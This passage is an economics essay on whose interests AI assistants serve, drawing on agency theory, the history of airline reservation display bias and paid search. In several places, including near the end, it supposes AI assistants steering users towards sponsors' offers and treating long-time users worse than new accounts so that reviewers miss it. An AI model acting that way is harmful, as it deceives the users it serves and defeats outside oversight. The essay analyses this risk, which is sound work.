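# Whose interests AI assistants serve: the principal-agent problem in AI platforms, advertising and search

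## What a principal-agent problem is, and who an AI assistant works for

A principal-agent problem is the conflict that can arise when one party, the agent, makes choices for another, the principal, and has interests of its own. It can arise between a client and a lawyer, or between shareholders and the managers who run their company. It can also arise when someone asks a search engine or an AI assistant which flight to take. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product that uses a large language model to answer questions or carry out tasks for a user. The company that operates it, the platform, decides how it behaves. That company may earn more by serving a sponsor, a third party that pays it for attention or sales, than by serving the user.

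Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages someone else to do a job and gives that person some authority to decide. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always choose what the principal would have wanted. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, had noted that principals accept this because, for some tasks, the whole point of having an agent is that the agent knows more. For example, a user who knew enough to check an assistant's advice on flights would have had little reason to ask for it.

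In computing, "agent" also means software that acts on its own, for instance by browsing shops and placing orders. Such an AI agent is not necessarily an agent in the economist's sense. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no satisfaction from being paid. Any commission goes to the platform, whose staff train the model, write its standing instructions and choose which offers it can see. So when a user asks for a flight, the economic agent is the company running the platform, which acts through the software.

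### A $42 commission

Suppose two flights suit a user equally well apart from price. One costs $300 and pays the platform no commission. The other costs $420 and pays it $42. If the assistant recommends the more expensive flight, the user pays an extra $120, of which the platform gets $42 and the airline gets the rest. This is steering, which means moving a user towards an option because it pays the platform more, not because it suits the user better. Whether a platform would do this for $42 depends on how much later business it would lose, and economists have worked out this condition in formal models.

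If the user paid the platform $50 to recommend the $300 flight, the user would still be $70 better off and the platform $8 better off. But the user cannot check what the $50 bought, and the platform could take both the fee and the commission. A paid subscription therefore does not by itself establish whose interests an assistant serves.

Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) distinguishes two reasons why a principal cannot check an agent's work. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, as when a patient cannot tell how careful a doctor has been. With hidden information, the principal may see what the agent did but not know whether it was right, because the agent knew something the principal did not. The flight example involves both, because the user sees the recommendation but not the other fares or how the platform ranked them.

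*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out the standard model of hidden action. The agent chooses an effort level *e*, which carries a private cost *c*(*e*). Effort and luck produce a result *x*. The principal sees *x* but not *e*, so the payment *s*(*x*) can depend only on the result. The principal keeps *x* − *s*(*x*), and the agent ends up with *u*(*s*(*x*)) − *c*(*e*), where *u* is the value the agent puts on the money. The principal chooses the payment rule that leaves the principal the most on average, provided that the agent prefers the intended effort to any other and the job to the next best one. The best rule resembles a statistical inference, in that it pays more after results that are more likely under high effort than under low effort, and less after results that are more likely under low effort.

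If the agent dislikes risk, this arrangement is usually still worse than one in which the principal can watch the agent. But Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if it adds to what the result already shows about that action.

That test explains why the user may never find out that the assistant steered. The flight leaves on time and the seat is fine. Because the two flights are equally good, the user's satisfaction with the trip, or a five-star rating, doesn't show whether the assistant steered. To find out, the user would have to look up the fare they did not see, which takes the time they had hoped to save. Suppose the assistant steers one booking in ten and a proper search takes time the user values at $15. Steering then costs the user an average of $12 per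 booking, which is less than the value of that time, so a sensible user never checks.

Even a user who looks and finds the $300 fare learns little about whether the assistant steered them, because fares change and assistants make mistakes. Suppose an honest assistant would name the more expensive flight by mistake in 20 of 100 searches, and a steering one would name it in 40. The steering assistant is then only twice as likely to make any single bad recommendation. Someone who ran a thousand searches would see about 400 bad recommendations instead of 200, and could easily tell which kind of assistant it was. A researcher or regulator can do that, but hardly any traveller will.

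Jensen and Meckling define agency cost as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains after both. In the flight example, monitoring is the $15 search. Bonding might be a promise to refund the difference if the user finds an equally good flight for less. The remaining loss is the $12, minus whatever the guarantee recovers. They also insist that a positive agency cost does not prove waste, since perfect loyalty might cost more to secure than it would save. A free assistant that saves its user an hour of searching but loses them $12 may still be worth having.

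### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

A user could look up a fare, but much of what people ask assistants about is harder to check. Economists use the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. The term goes back to *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts these goods with clothes, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and with wine, whose quality a buyer learns by drinking it.

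The usual example is car repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only an adjustment but gets a new engine. The car runs well afterwards, as it would have with the adjustment, so the owner cannot tell that the new engine was unnecessary. Similarly, someone who buys an insurance policy or a course of vitamins on an assistant's recommendation may be unable to tell that they didn't need it.

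Their survey also contains some evidence that experts respond to financial incentives. A Swiss study found that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their relatives to have one of seven major operations. That comparison is only suggestive, because doctors' families might differ from other people in health or in their willingness to have surgery. The evidence from childbirth is more directly about money. The frequency of caesareans moved with the gap between what health insurance programmes paid for them and for normal deliveries.

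In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers in such markets choose to deal honestly when customers are alike, when it makes sense to have the diagnosis and the repair done in the same place, and when the customer either can verify which treatment was given or has legal protection against getting too little. AI assistants fit those conditions badly, since their users want very different things and cannot see how the platform chose. Users can get a second opinion more easily than the driver at the garage, because asking a rival assistant takes seconds, and this helps as long as the same airline is not paying both assistants.

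### Several principals, some of them out of sight

So far the user has been the only principal, but a working assistant answers to others too. The developer that trained the model wants to earn revenue and avoid scandal. A business that deploys the model, such as a travel site with its own booking assistant, wants customers to book on its site. An advertiser pays for attention, and a merchant (here the airline) pays when a sale goes through. One company can have more than one of these roles.

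AI companies are fairly open about some of this. When Anthropic presented its new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it used the economists' term "principals" for itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and end users. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the document as playing a crucial part in training. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI aimed for models that serve users and developers, and also listed the goal of protecting its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. In a later account of the document, OpenAI said it intended to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

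Neither company's list of parties includes advertisers or merchants. An airline would therefore have to influence the answer through a listed party, such as the platform or the travel site that writes the assistant's instructions. These documents are also statements of intent, and a user cannot check from inside a conversation whether the assistant follows them or how it ranked the fares.

Economists call the general situation common agency. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study one agent whose choice affects several principals with conflicting wishes, each of whom independently tries to influence that choice. Some common agents get their authority from the principals, as brokers in travel, insurance and real estate do. Others make decisions that happen to matter to outsiders. An AI assistant combines the two. When a user delegates the choice of a flight, the airline, which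 delegated nothing, gains a reason to influence the assistant.

In their model, each principal offers the agent a reward for each possible outcome, and the agent responds only to the total. They prove that the principals as a group always pay the minimum needed to induce the action the agent takes, though that action may still be a poor one. If being unable to observe the agent's action would hurt the principals even when they cooperated, their failure to cooperate generally makes things worse. In the flight example, the rewards total $42 for the more expensive flight and nothing for the cheaper one, because the user of a free assistant has attached no payment to the outcome. The user offers future business instead, and could take it elsewhere.

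*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for model providers, advertisers and others whose interests may shape what an AI agent does while the user believes that it answers to the user alone. The idea adds concealment to common agency. A user who doesn't know that an airline is paying has no reason to discount the advice or look elsewhere.

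On this reading, whether an advertiser is a shadow principal depends on what it does. An airline that buys a marked advertisement beside an answer is not one, but it becomes one if its money changes the answer. Stocker and Lehr offer an argument without measurements, and they say the problem is familiar from search engines and social media. They think the difference now is that people work more closely with AI agents and can see less of what shapes them.

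### Ads, steering and targeting

Public argument about advertising in AI assistants tends to run together three practices that the flight example keeps apart.

A platform can show a labelled ad. The assistant recommends the $300 flight, and a box marked "sponsored" underneath offers the one at $420. The ad may tempt the user, but the user knows it comes from an advertiser and can still compare it with the organic result (the answer chosen without payment). A platform can also steer the answer, so that the assistant recommends the $420 flight. Or it can use conversations to target ads. A user who mentioned a funeral last week sees an airline's offer because of that remark, but the recommendation doesn't change. The complaint about targeting concerns privacy, and perhaps the exploitation of someone at a bad moment.

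A platform could sell labelled, closely targeted ads without altering an answer, so proof that it sells them is not proof of steering. But the two are connected. Selling ads gives the platform paying customers who would like better placement, and an ad whose label few users notice has about the same effect on them as steering would. What the platform learns about users for targeting would also help it judge which of them are unlikely to check a fare.

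### The claim under test

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one side as a lawyer should, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker. They judge today's platforms to be go-betweens that work for themselves and expect AI agents under platform control to do the same, so they want users to have their own agents. They write that platforms have "enshittified", a word they borrow from Cory Doctorow. The claim is that a platform serves its users while it is attracting them and sells influence over them once they rely on it. This claim has four parts, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

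1. The motive exists: platforms can earn more by favouring sponsors than by serving users. The flight shows only that this is possible. Commission rates and advertising revenue show how much money is at stake. Motive here does not require a plan. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, and a team that tuned an assistant for revenue per conversation could produce steering without anybody having ordered it.

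2. Reliance weakens the restraint. If a user's only hold on the platform is the threat to leave, anything that makes leaving harder loosens that hold. Stocker and Lehr observe that the better an AI agent serves people, the more they trust and depend on it, and the more exposed they are if it turns against them. Kapoor and colleagues expect users who hand over everyday transactions to have less and less chance to check for themselves, and expect an assistant with years of knowledge about its user to be very hard to give up. This is plausible reasoning about products that were young when they wrote. Better evidence would be a case where steering grew as switching costs did.

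3. Platforms have acted on the motive. This is a question about the historical record, and the order of events matters. A company that sold position from its first day would confirm that platforms sell influence, but it would count against the idea that they serve users first. Worse results after a company becomes dominant are not enough either, since spam or plain neglect could produce them too.

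4. AI assistants do this already, or will. An experiment in which a model favours a sponsor on instruction shows that steering is feasible. It does not show that any company has given the instruction. There is also a serious case for expecting the opposite. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, argue that AI agents could compare every offer, see through confusing contracts and ignore the nudges that work on people, which would take away much of what sellers now earn from customers' mistakes. Their optimism depends on who supplies the agent. One that the marketplace itself lends to its customers, like shoes at a bowling alley, may steer them towards whatever suits the marketplace.

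## Airline reservation screens and early search engines sell position, 1976 to 2013

In 1976 American Airlines began installing terminals for its reservation system, Sabre, in travel agencies. United did the same with its system, Apollo. A travel agent could now use one terminal to look up flights on many airlines, book a seat and print the ticket. But the terminal belonged to an airline that was also selling its own seats, and the traveller, often on the telephone, never saw the screen.

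*Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) describes a committee of airlines that began work on a shared reservation system in the mid-1970s. The effort failed after United and American, the two largest domestic carriers, pulled out. American reported that the first 200 installations of its own system brought in $20.1 million a year in extra passenger revenue, a 500% return on the investment, according to Edelman's *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* (2009).

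In 1978 the US government stopped controlling fares and routes. The number of fares multiplied, and travellers turned to travel agents to sort through them. The number of travel agency locations grew from about 12,000 in 1976 to 27,000 roughly a decade later, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. By 1983 travel agents booked about 60% of flights, and the reservation systems Sabre and Apollo together handled 70% of the domestic revenue booked through agents.

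### How the screen favoured its owner

A screen had room for about eight flights, so each system needed a rule for ordering flights. One common rule put nonstop flights first, then flights with a stop, then connections. Other rules scored each flight on its duration and how far its departure was from the time the traveller requested. An airline that owned a system could favour its own flights by adjusting the score, a practice the industry called display bias.

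*United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a federal appeals ruling from the Seventh Circuit, gives a hypothetical case. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. A neutral system that scores flights by their minutes from noon gives Frontier 0 and United 25. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to every competitor, Frontier's score becomes 30 and United's flight moves to the top. The screen still shows the true departure times, so an alert travel agent isn't fooled. But enough penalties can push a better flight onto the next screen, which the agent sees only by pressing a button.

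In a December 1981 memo cited in Wikipedia's *Sabre (travel reservation system)*, American Airlines' own analysts found that travel agents picked the flight on the first line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of position, since a decent ranking puts the best flight first anyway. The Department of Transportation, which later took over regulation of these systems, accepted that point but concluded that a higher position also won bookings by itself.

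American seems to have grown bolder as it learned this. According to the same article, it began by adjusting the weight given to factors such as flight length. In late 1981, New York Air started flying from La Guardia to Detroit in competition with American, and its flights soon dropped to the bottom of the Sabre screen. Bookings fell sharply, and the airline went from eight Detroit flights a day to none. Sabre also withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where American competed. An internal American memo is strong evidence for the Continental episode. The New York Air account rests on a Justice Department filing, and the airline could have lost the route for other reasons.

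Other airlines reluctantly paid to appear in the systems at all. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buying airline tickets requires a sharp eye for computer 'bias'* reported in 1982 that these airlines bought space while the system's owner got first billing. The Seventh Circuit noted that owners generally charged closer competitors more, and Edelman adds that owners could also charge for preferred placement.

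A 1983 analysis for United estimated how much the bias earned. It put United's revenue from an agency 13% higher if the agency used Apollo rather than a competing airline's system. United later argued that half of this was business it had avoided losing, and put the true gain at 6.6%. GAO thought the evidence was too weak to settle the figure, but found that both owners had understated their systems' profits by leaving out such revenue.

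American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". That fits badly with the idea that a platform begins by serving its users and only later works against them. American had the motive early and went further in acting on it later. By then, travel agents also found it hard to leave. GAO describes contracts under which an agency that cancelled early owed 80% of the fees for the remaining years, but no one has shown that these contracts increased bias.

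### The 1984 rules and how owners adapted

After complaints from travel agents and smaller airlines, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, issued rules that took effect in November 1984. The rules barred reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank or select flights on their main displays, and required them to charge all airlines the same fees. The Seventh Circuit upheld the rules, finding that the Board could ban a practice that tends to deceive consumers without first proving that it had deceived anyone.

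Owners found several ways around the rules. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) reports that some built biased secondary displays, because the rule covered only the main display. The department got them to stop, then banned the practice in 1992.

A subtler method was to choose a ranking rule that named no airline but favored the owner's flights. United ran its network through hubs, where passengers change planes, so it could offer connections at many times of day. Alaska Airlines flew more single-plane services with a stop on the way. In the 1990s Apollo began to give heavy weight to the gap between the requested departure time and the flight's departure time, which helped the airline with the most departures. On the route from Seattle to Burbank, Apollo could list an Alaska flight well below connections that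 left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated its loss at $15 million a year. The department responded with a narrower rule about single-plane flights and journey times. It did not require every ranking to reflect what consumers prefer, having doubted in 1992 that there was a single best way to order flights.

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Delta accused American of keeping two timetables and giving Sabre the one with shorter flight times, which moved American's flights up the screen. GAO found that when United and American adopted uniform booking fees, some airlines' charges rose by as much as 264% on Apollo and 600% on Sabre, while others' fell.

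Even after rules removed bias from the main display, the airlines that owned reservation systems still earned substantial extra ticket revenue. GAO told Congress in 1988 that the Transportation Department attributed this to a "halo effect", the goodwill between an airline and the travel agencies that used its system. Airlines paid for some of this goodwill. *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides*, by the department's inspector general, described extra commissions that airlines paid travel agencies for steering business their way. Agencies could also buy software that rearranged the screen, or displayed reminders, in favour of the airlines that paid. The rules had restrained the companies that supplied the screens, but travel agents had a conflict of interest too, and passengers were unlikely to know about these arrangements.

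### Why the rules ended

The rules lasted twenty years. Under the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), most of them lapsed that January and the ban on display bias lapsed on 31 July. The main reason was that US airlines no longer owned the systems, so no system had flights of its own to favour. The second reason was that the internet let airlines use their own websites as leverage in negotiations. GAO found that the share of tickets booked online had risen from 7% in 1999 to 30% in 2002.

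What makes the decision odd is that the department still expected bias. Independent systems had made plain that they wanted to sell it, and the department reasoned that airlines would buy only if it worked. Several parties argued that competition would take care of the problem. The department's answer is one of the better accounts of why the threat to leave can fail:

- A travel agent short of time will not search several screens. In a 2001 survey, only 13% of those with internet access often checked there for lower fares.
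- Many agencies would face significant costs if they changed systems.
- A traveller who got a worse flight would probably assume that the better one had sold out, and so would have no reason to blame the screen or change travel agent.

Arrow called this difficulty hidden information. But the department trusted that people would soon have enough other sources to deter serious bias, and gave the industry six months to prepare.

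Competition between reservation systems had benefited travel agencies rather than airlines. Edelman reports that in 2002 airlines paid systems an average of $4.25 per flight segment, and that systems passed $1 to $1.70 of such fees to the travel agency as an incentive. Agencies therefore chose the system that paid them most. They had no direct reason to care about airlines' costs, and their only reason to want an unbiased screen was to keep their customers happy.

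Reservation systems could still use display position against airlines after the airlines sold them. In a dispute that reached the courts in 2011, American accused Sabre, its former subsidiary, of pushing American's flights down the display and more than doubling its fees, according to a filing in *American Airlines Inc v. Travelport Limited et al*. American quickly won an injunction, according to CAPA's *American battles for ownership of customer*. Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* explains that American could do so because the larger airlines had written a ban on bias into their contracts, although the law no longer forbade it. Small airlines might lack such a clause, and travellers were not party to the contracts.

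### Brin and Page's warning

Web search engines had the same ordering problem, with far more items to rank. In 1998 two doctoral students at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, described a prototype called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Google ranked a page partly by how many other pages linked to it and how important those pages were. Advertising was then the main business model for commercial search, and in an appendix Brin and Page wrote that they expected engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

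In their first example, a search for "cellular phone", Google's top results included a study of how phones distract drivers, because many important pages linked to it. A search engine that sold phone ads would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

Brin and Page then distinguished the open sale of position from less visible bias. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold companies the top place for particular searches, which caused an uproar, and OpenText faded as a search engine. But an engine could instead add a small factor to the scores of friendly companies and subtract one from competitors' scores. They thought this would be very hard to detect, since even experts struggle to judge a search engine, and that the market would probably tolerate it. The method resembles United's 30-minute penalty, except that a web page has no departure time against which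 to check its place.

Even without favouritism in its ranking, a search engine that earns money from a gap in its results has less reason to fill it. Brin and Page noticed that one major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search. Better organic results would have made the ad unnecessary, and the engine might have lost the money. Brin and Page couldn't show that anyone had left the homepage out on purpose, but their argument didn't depend on it.

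In an appendix to their 1998 paper on Google, Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic. Google became a company that year and started selling ads in 2000. In January, Battelle (2007) wrote in *For What It's Worth* that he was rereading the appendix because of the growing number of ads in Google's results.

### Auctions for clicks

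The entrepreneur Bill Gross launched GoTo.com, later renamed Overture, in 1998 and sold its search rankings openly. Advertisers bid an amount per click for each search term, the highest bidder appeared first, and the page displayed the bids. Gross argued that spammers had overrun free results, and that a company would pay for visitors only if it had something they wanted. GoTo's history suggests that some users will accept paid ranking when they can see the price. It is a poor example of a platform that began to favor advertisers over its users, because it sold position from the start.

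Google kept its organic results separate and placed text ads above and beside them under the label "Sponsored Links". In 2002 it began to sell these ads by the click, changing GoTo's method in two ways. It ranked ads by the bid multiplied by the expected click rate, and it charged each advertiser only the minimum needed to keep its position. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) explains the advantage of the second change. When advertisers pay exactly what they bid, each keeps revising its bid to stay just above the next one, so prices never settle.

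Suppose two airlines want a single ad position on searches for flights to Denver. Airline A bids $2.00 a click, and 2% of users who see its ad would click. Airline B bids $1.00, and 6% would click. GoTo would put A first. It would get 20 clicks per thousand searches and collect $40. Google multiplies:

- A: $2.00 × 0.02 = $0.04 per search
- B: $1.00 × 0.06 = $0.06 per search

So B wins and pays about $0.67 per click ($0.04 ÷ 0.06), the lowest bid that keeps it ahead of A. With 60 clicks per thousand searches, Google also collects $40 in this example, but three times as many users see an ad they want to open.

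This was a real improvement for users, and it is the best argument that advertising and good search are compatible. But a click shows that the user found the ad appealing or mistook it for something else, not that the flight was a good buy. The auction also compares ads only with each other, so the formula does not account for cases where the best flight is in the first organic result.

The formula also gives the platform an interest in how its labels look. Suppose a clearer label makes users a quarter less likely to click on any ad. Both airlines' click rates fall in proportion, so B still wins and pays $0.67 per click, but it gets 45 clicks and Google collects $30. Google would lose a quarter of its revenue from that search until advertisers bid more, which they might eventually do if the remaining clicks more often led to sales.

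### Whether users could recognise the ads

US regulators relied on labels from the start. In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, that several search engines were mixing paid listings into their results. The FTC's staff took no formal action, but in June 2002 they wrote to search companies asking them to distinguish paid placements from other results clearly and conspicuously. They also asked the companies to explain any use of paid inclusion, where a company pays to have its pages indexed but is not promised a particular rank. The staff cited a survey in which 60% of US internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently.

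*Search Engine Users* (Fallows, 2005), a survey for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, found that only 38% of searchers knew there were both paid and unpaid results, despite labels. About one in six said they could always tell which were which, yet 68% considered search engines a fair and unbiased source. The survey measured what people thought they knew, which may differ from how they behaved. Someone who had never heard of paid results may still have skipped the shaded box of ads by habit.

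In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) gave people working search pages and, for a random subset, labelled the ads "Paid Advertisements". These users clicked on 25% fewer ads than users who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". The effect was largest in commercial searches and among people with little education, low incomes or little experience online. Because the wording was assigned at random, the label must have caused the drop. It may have put some people off ads that would have served them well. But the users who saw the new label also correctly reported that they had clicked on fewer ads, which suggests that they understood the page better.

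Meanwhile, ads had come to look more like ordinary search results. Google replaced "Sponsored Links" with "Ads" in late 2010, and the coloured background behind the top ads grew fainter over the years. In June 2013 the FTC's staff wrote again, to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones in fields such as shopping and travel. They said that ads had become harder to tell from organic results, especially the ads directly above those results, and cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise the top ads as distinct. They asked for stronger shading or a clear border, and for a plain text label close to the ad. Later that year Google made the text label more prominent by putting a small yellow "Ad" tag beside each ad, but removed the shading that had set the ads apart as a block.

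### Paid listings in Google's product search

Google had run a free product search since 2002, first under the name Froogle. When it sold shares to the public in 2004, it told investors that shoppers could trust those results because merchants did not pay to be included. In May 2012 it announced that merchants would have to pay. By that autumn its US product search, now called Google Shopping, listed only merchants who paid, and ranked their offers by a mixture of relevance and bid. Google gave an explanation similar to Gross's, that merchants who pay have a reason to keep their prices and stock information up to date.

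Of the cases up to 2013, this case comes closest to the pattern of serving users first and selling influence later. Listings were free for ten years, and then only shops that paid could appear. Users could tell from a "Sponsored" label on the main results page that the listings were paid for, but not which shops were missing. The policy change alone does not show whether shoppers ended up with worse offers. Microsoft responded with an advertising campaign urging people to switch to its own search engine, Bing.

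Microsoft's campaign assumed that users could easily switch search engines. Google's executives agreed, often saying that competition was "one click away". The FTC's letters assumed that users who could recognise an ad could deal with it. Clear labels and the fear of losing users were together supposed to stop search engines from biasing organic results. Searchers could try another engine far more easily than a travel agency could replace Sabre, and in the Pew survey, 45% said they would stop using search engines that did not make paid results clear. But most searchers did not know that paid results existed, so they could hardly have known when to switch.

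## Economic models of steering and reliance, 1981 to 2019

When Google's executives said that competition was one click away, they were relying on the old idea that a company treats its customers well because it wants them to come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this incentive is enough to keep a company honest. They assumed that no court enforces a promise of quality, that customers can judge quality only after buying, and that managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. A company that cheats makes a one-off gain but loses the profit from later sales, so it stays honest as long as the expected loss is larger than the gain.

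### When honesty pays

For a platform deciding whether to steer a user, the condition is

*d* × *V* > *g*

where *g* is what the platform gains by steering, *d* is the share of steered users who leave because of it, and *V* is the future profit from a user who stays.

In the earlier example of two equally good flights, one pays the platform a $42 commission. Suppose 30% of steered users leave, and each was worth $200 in future profit. The platform's expected loss per steered user is $60, which exceeds the commission, so honesty is more profitable. Now suppose users come to rely on the assistant, so that only 10% leave, but each is worth $400. The expected loss falls to $40, and steering is more profitable. If 10% leave but each is worth $500, the expected loss is $50, and honesty is again more profitable.

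So reliance has opposing effects on a platform's incentive to treat users well. Users who depend on an assistant are slower to leave when treated badly, but each of them is also worth more to the platform. Both effects can have the same cause. Suppose a user brings in $40 of profit a year, ignoring interest. If a fifth of users leave each year for reasons unrelated to steering, the average user stays five years and is worth $200. If reliance cuts that share to a tenth, the average user stays ten years and is worth $400. If it cuts the share to 8%, the average user is worth $500.

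As users come to rely on a platform, fewer leave when it steers them, but each is worth more to it. The claim that platforms sell influence over these users assumes that the first effect matters more, which may not be true. In this example departures fall to a third of their earlier level, so a user's worth would have to triple, to $600, to keep the restraint as strong as before, though anything above $420 would still deter the platform from steering for a $42 commission. Which effect matters more depends largely on why users stay. Someone who has got out of the habit of comparing fares is less likely to notice steering, which lowers *d* but may barely raise *V*. An assistant that has become far more useful than its competitors loses more with each user who leaves.

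The restraint is much stronger in Klein and Leffler's model, because customers there share information at no cost, so a company that cheats one customer loses them all. A platform with a million users worth $200 each would then risk $200 million by taking a single $42 commission. In practice, travellers seldom look up the fare they weren't shown. If one steered user in twenty finds out, and 60% of those leave, then *d* is only 3%, and a user would have to be worth more than $1,400 before honesty was more profitable.

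Outside investigators can make up for some of this. Suppose the platform steers 100,000 of its million users and earns $4.2 million. If there is a 10% chance that a newspaper exposes it, and 30% of all users then leave, the expected loss is $6 million, so the platform has a reason to stay honest even if no traveller checks anything. If the users are the more reliant ones, only 10% leave and each is worth $400. The expected loss is then $4 million, and steering pays.

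Klein and Leffler also found that, even when customers are well informed, a company stays honest only if it earns something that it would lose by cheating. With an interest rate of 5%, cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the profit the company would make each period by staying honest. If every steered user left for good, a platform that made a little over $2 a year from each would turn down the $42. But in a perfectly competitive market, the price falls to the cost of production, so an honest company makes no such profit and cheating always pays. Customers who want quality therefore have to pay more than it costs to produce, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money".

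A platform that offers a free assistant at a loss gives up no profit today when a user leaves. Only the profit it hopes to make from users later discourages it from steering them, and if that profit will come from sponsors, it also gives the platform a reason to steer.

A company's incentive to be honest also depends on how long it expects to stay in business. If both sides know when it will close, it has no reason to be honest in its last period. Customers expect that, so it has no reason to be honest in the period before either, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this. A platform that is running out of money, or expects to lose its users to a better product anyway, is closer to its last period than a secure one. It may therefore have a stronger reason to steer users, which counts against the idea that dominance is what makes a platform dangerous.

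### Low prices first, high prices later

The condition above treats the departure rate as given, but that rate depends largely on switching costs, which are the money, time or convenience a user loses by moving to a rival. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the theory. Switching costs give a seller power over its existing customers. Sellers anticipate this, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars.

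Suppose it costs any company $100 a year to serve a customer, and switching costs the customer $30. In the second year, the customer's current supplier can charge up to $130 before a rival's $100 offer becomes attractive. In the first year, companies compete for that $30 of future profit by cutting their prices to $70. Over two years the customer pays $200, the same as if switching were free.

Customers who are treated well at first and worse later therefore do not necessarily lose overall. *Coordination and Lock-In* argues that competition to win customers in the first place can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. But Farrell and Klemperer conclude that companies probably make their products incompatible too often, because incompatibility is often more profitable, especially for dominant companies, even when it is inefficient. They favour policies that lower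 switching costs by making products compatible.

A platform that steers a user collects only part of what the user loses, unlike a company that charges a high price. When a company overcharges an existing customer by $30, it collects the full $30 and can afford to spend up to that much on winning the customer. When a platform steers a user to the $420 flight, it collects only $42 of the user's $120 loss. Even if competition forced the platform to pass on the whole commission in advance, as free features or generous usage limits, the user would recover the other $78 only if competition also led airlines to cut fares by that much.

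Switching costs can also explain the timing, even if nobody planned it. A company that must treat all its customers alike has to choose between profiting from old customers and attracting new ones. While it is growing fast, new customers matter more, so it treats everyone well. Once most potential users have signed up, it has few new customers to attract and more reason to profit from the ones it has. Google's product search fits this pattern better than American Airlines does.

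The assumption that everybody gets the same treatment fits AI assistants poorly. Everyone can see a shop's price list, but an assistant writes a separate answer for each person and may know how long that person has used it. A platform could give newcomers its best advice while steering long-time users. It would then not need to wait for growth to slow before it began steering, and reviewers who tested the assistant with new accounts would see only the advice given to newcomers.

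### Making people search longer

Neither theory explains what an intermediary does with its power. In *Why do intermediaries divert search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2011) studied search diversion, a common practice in which an intermediary could make things easier to find but chooses not to. For example, supermarkets put milk at the back so that shoppers walk past other goods, and shopping malls place their most popular stores far apart.

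In their basic model, one intermediary stands between users and two shops. Each user prefers one of the shops, but only the intermediary knows which. It sends a user to the preferred shop first with probability *q*, and earns money whenever someone visits a shop. Visits take time, and some users mind this more than others. If *q* is below 1, some users visit the wrong shop first, perhaps buy something there, and then go on to the right one. The intermediary earns more from each of them, but users with little patience stop using it.

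An example shows that the balance can go either way. Suppose there are 100 users, for whom a visit to the preferred shop is worth $10 and a visit to the other is worth $1. Each visit also takes time, which users value at anywhere from nothing to $10, spread evenly. With perfect recommendations, all 100 use the service, and the ten who value that time at less than $1 visit both shops anyway. If the intermediary sends people to a shop at random, the 30 who value their time most stay away.

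| Intermediary earns per visit | Perfect recommendations | Random recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| $1 from the preferred shop, $3 from the other | $130 | $190 |
| $3 from the preferred shop, $1 from the other | $310 | $250 |

Diversion is profitable in the first row because the intermediary earns more from the shops that people like less. Hagiu and Jullien cite fashion magazines, whose publishers earn most of their money from advertisers and whose readers struggle to find the articles. They expect the same of malls, where popular stores often get low rents because they draw crowds, and the owner profits from the rest. An assistant that earned a commission only from the less popular airlines would be in a similar position.

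A second motive for diversion works through prices. A shop whose visitors all prefer it can charge a lot. If the intermediary also sends it people who are lukewarm, the shop has to lower its price to sell to them, and lower prices attract more users to the intermediary. Some diversion might therefore leave users better off, although its direct effect on them is always bad.

#### What users can see, and what they pay

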